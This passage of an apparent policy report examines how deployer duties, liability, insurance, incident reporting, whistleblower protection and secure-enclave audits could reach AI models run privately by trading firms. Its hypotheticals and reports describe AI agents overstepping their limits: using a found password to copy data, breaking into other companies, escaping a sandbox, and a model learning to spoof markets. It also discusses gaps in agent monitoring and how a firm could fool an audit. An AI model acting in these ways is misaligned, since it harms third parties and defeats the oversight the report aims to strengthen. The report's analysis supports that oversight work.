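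That law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed it from February to June 2026, and that it drew heavy industry criticism and a challenge in federal court. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it.

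Colorado's new AI law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer. If a bank's model leads it to refuse someone a loan, the bank will have to disclose that it uses the model and explain the refusal. The applicant will also have a right to correct wrong data and to meaningful review by a person, as described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

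This would reveal almost nothing about a trading firm's price model, which processes quotes and trades rather than personal data, and a decision to sell a million shares is not a decision about a consumer. If the firm used AI to sift job applications from people in Colorado, the law would probably cover that tool. But it would not cover an agent with access to every password in the company, as long as the agent made no important decisions about consumers.

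The 2024 law would have missed the price model too, but lawmakers could adapt its annual impact assessments. SB 26-189 drops both those assessments and the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Suppose a law required an assessment from every organisation whose AI agents can run code on live systems or spend more than $100,000 without approval. A trading firm would then have to list those agents, what each can do, and who can stop it. That list would be more useful than a count of the firm's chips for judging the risk of a runaway agent.

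Such a law would cover so many businesses that a regulator could check only a few of the assessments. Penalties would also have to be larger than those in Colorado's SB 26-189, which are at most $20,000 per violation. Jane Street's reported trading revenue in 2025 averaged that much every 16 seconds. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Colorado law.

Congress has mostly concentrated on developers. The House's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require deployers as well as developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. A trading firm that gave an agent unnecessary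 internet access might break that duty if the agent attacked another company.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay the victim. It needs no inspectors and can apply to a company that no regulator has heard of. But it reveals very little in advance, because a trading firm would have to hand over its training records and messages only after somebody had suffered a loss, identified the firm and sued it.

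The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses from OpenAI after the July break-in, even though nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

The result is less clear when the developer and the user are different companies. Suppose a trading firm downloads an open-weight model, turns it into an agent, and gives it broad access to the internet. The agent breaks into a company that sells market data. A rule aimed at developers might make the model's developer pay, even though the trading firm chose what the agent could do. If the developer is in China, the victim may struggle to collect anything.

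In Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security explains that current law doesn't settle whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to rely on.

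A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would fit private developers better. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces or "substantially modifies" a covered product, including for their own commercial use. Its definition of a deployer also includes firms that use a product only for themselves. A hedge fund that fine-tuned a model for its own traders could therefore be both a developer and a deployer if the model was a covered product.

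The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. If a court blamed a trading firm for 80% of a $100 million loss and a lab for 20%, and the trading firm was bankrupt, the lab would owe the full $100 million. This rule protects victims and gives labs a reason to care how customers use their models, although a lab has little control over a model that anyone can download.

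Liability deters a firm only up to the value of what the firm owns. Suppose a trading firm has $500 million and runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

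Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge at least $10 million a year, though perhaps much less if the firm showed that its agent couldn't reach outside systems. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to check the firm's controls. But insurers have few past claims to help them estimate the chance of such an accident, and some are becoming more cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

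Liability would also do little about a market crash. Courts generally don't let investors sue a stranger in negligence for a purely financial loss, and it would be very hard to show which of a hundred firms caused a particular fall in price.

Liability has support from people who disagree about most other AI issues. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Representative Trahan, who is also behind the FRONTIER Act, proposed a CLAIM Act in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

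A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. However, the bill covers only frontier developers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage companies from releasing open models. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a lab that has to pay for its customers' accidents may prefer to do the work itself.

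None of these American proposals appears to have become law by early December. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for a replacement in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parliament's centrist parties were divided over the idea.

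### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Suppose a trading firm's AI agent finds another team's password in a shared file and uses it to copy some data. Staff notice, change the password and go back to work. Nobody has lost money, so the firm has no reason to tell anyone. If a law required every company to report such events, a regulator might receive similar reports from nine other firms that use the same open-weight model, and could warn the model's other users.

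But a firm can report only what it notices. METR found gaps in agent monitoring even at Anthropic, which has specialists working on the problem. A firm might also decide that an embarrassing event didn't meet the definition of an incident. Whistleblower protection partly makes up for this, because an employee who disagrees can go to the government.

The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump set up in October 2026, made the widest recent demand for incident reports. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, the group declared that "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", as Eastland reports. The group was addressing AI developers, though its statement, read literally, could include a hedge fund with its own model. It threatened consequences without specifying any.

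The detailed rules are narrower. IAPP's *A view from DC* finds that the three state frontier laws and the June House draft have similar requirements for incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all tied to foundation models. The state laws also cap a company's total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's incident reports as coming from frontier labs, but the bill would let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could extend the reporting duty to other companies.

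Financial firms already have to report some incidents under other laws. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, investment firms and many other financial companies to report major technology failures. A firm might have to report an incident in which an agent disrupted its trading systems, but probably not the stolen password in the example, because nothing stopped working.

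Employees of American trading firms can also report breaches of securities law to the SEC. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects. This gives employees a strong incentive to report a program that has learned to spoof, but it is much less help to an engineer who sees an agent escape from its sandbox without breaking any securities law.

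The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would help that engineer more. It would protect workers who report that developing, deploying or using AI poses a serious danger to public safety or national security, whether or not their employer has trained a frontier model. It does not appear to have passed.

### An audit inside a secure enclave

Under each measure so far, an outsider would have to rely on records or on someone's account of a private model. An audit could test the model itself, but a trading firm would fear that the auditor might copy or leak it. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried out a testing method meant to keep each side's secrets from the other, using a Google model.

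Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights, and AVERI didn't want Google to see its test questions, because a developer can train a model on the questions and make the score meaningless. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that in the past either the developer had to share its weights or the evaluator had to reveal its questions.

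The solution was a secure enclave, a protected environment whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but shouldn't be able to read its contents. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) works roughly as follows.

1. Google and AVERI each prepared their secret material. Google's was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model. AVERI's was a set of prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve at MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them.
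2. The partners started an enclave on Google's cloud, using a single Nvidia H100 chip.
3. The hardware produced a hash of the software inside the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. A signature on the fingerprint lets each side check that the enclave is running what they agreed on.
4. Google and AVERI sent their material to the enclave through encrypted connections. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange and would run code only after both sides had approved it.
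5. Each side could review the other's code. In the full design, either side may black out secret parts, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them, without Google seeing either the prompts or the answers.

Google's code did not fully meet the conditions in step 5. Some of it used Google's own components, which AVERI could not inspect or check against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software to confirm what it did. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the full design would require.

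The pilot showed that two organisations could use the method with material they wanted to protect. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the Gemini model in 2026 with its own secret prompts. But Trask and colleagues give no safety score for the model, and most of them work for Google or OpenMined, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

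#### Could a trading firm accept one?

A trading firm could use the same procedure, with few changes, for a general language model. The auditor would send prompts to test whether the model can write malicious code or will help with fraud. The firm would keep its weights secret, and the auditor could reuse the prompts at the next firm.

To test a price model, the auditor would send simulated market data and receive the model's orders. The answers would reveal something about the firm's strategy, but far less than the weights would. Sixty-four answers of "buy", "sell" or "hold" carry at most about 101 bits of information, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits. A few answers could still be valuable to a rival if they showed, for example, whether the firm buys during a crash.

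The enclave could reduce that leak further by releasing only a summary. Suppose ten firms each load a price model into the same enclave, which runs all ten on the same simulated crash. The enclave could then report only how much the firms would sell in total and how closely their orders matched. The regulator would learn about correlated trading without any firm seeing another's predictions. This would suit the AI stress tests that British lawmakers want, though no regulator appears to have tried it.

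A dishonest firm could submit a harmless model and trade with a different one. To prevent this, the firm could record a fingerprint of every model it deploys. The auditor would arrive without warning, fingerprint the live model, and check that it matches the fingerprint of the model tested in the enclave. A firm that retrains daily would need a new fingerprint every day, and the auditor would have to decide how often to repeat the test.

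Trading firms would also have reason to doubt the technology. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a similar system that Meta built to process private messages. Eight were severe enough that an attacker might have got past the privacy protections. In 2025 researchers also used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from enclaves, in an attack called TEE.fail that required physical access to the machine.

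A trading firm could reduce its own risk by running the enclave in its own data centre. Its model would then never leave the building, and most of the risk from a physical attack would fall on the auditor's test questions. These are easier to replace than a trading strategy, so this division of risk seems fair.

The extra computation is unlikely to be an obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware did. The method has not yet worked for the largest models, which need many chips. Some of the fastest price models run on specialised chips instead of GPUs, so an auditor would have to test a copy adapted to different hardware.

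The test also covers much less than an embedded assessment. An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't question the staff or find out whether the alarms work. The enclave test won't reveal, for example, that a trading firm has given a well-behaved model every password in the company.

A trading firm could probably accept an enclave audit, but it has little reason to volunteer for one. Google can use a good result to reassure customers, while a proprietary trading firm has no customers for its model. A regulator would have to require the audit, or a bank that lends to the firm might insist on one.

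American officials are interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a joint research agreement on testing models and data that must stay confidential. But no law appears to require anyone to undergo an enclave audit. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but that deadline doesn't apply to other firms.

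### Matching the routes to firms and harms

The table assumes that lawmakers extend each route to private firms.

| Route | Firms it would reach | Harm it could help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run reports | Firms that train one very large model | Secret development of a dangerous general model | Fine-tuned models and many small ones |
| Cloud customer checks | Firms that rent many chips | Secret development; large-scale misuse of rented chips | Privately owned data centres |
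| Chip registration and location checks | Firms that own many chips | Secret development; smuggling | What the chips compute |
| Duties on deployers | Any firm that runs AI agents | Agents with too much access; unfair decisions about consumers | Firms that ignore the law, including criminals |
| Liability and insurance | Firms with enough money or insurance to pay | Break-ins and accidents with an identifiable victim | Most losses from a market crash |
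| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Any firm with staff who notice problems | Loss of control; rule-breaking; the same fault at many firms | Problems that nobody notices |
| Enclave audits | Firms with their own or adapted models | Dangerous abilities; correlated trading, if several firms take part | Weak safeguards around the model |
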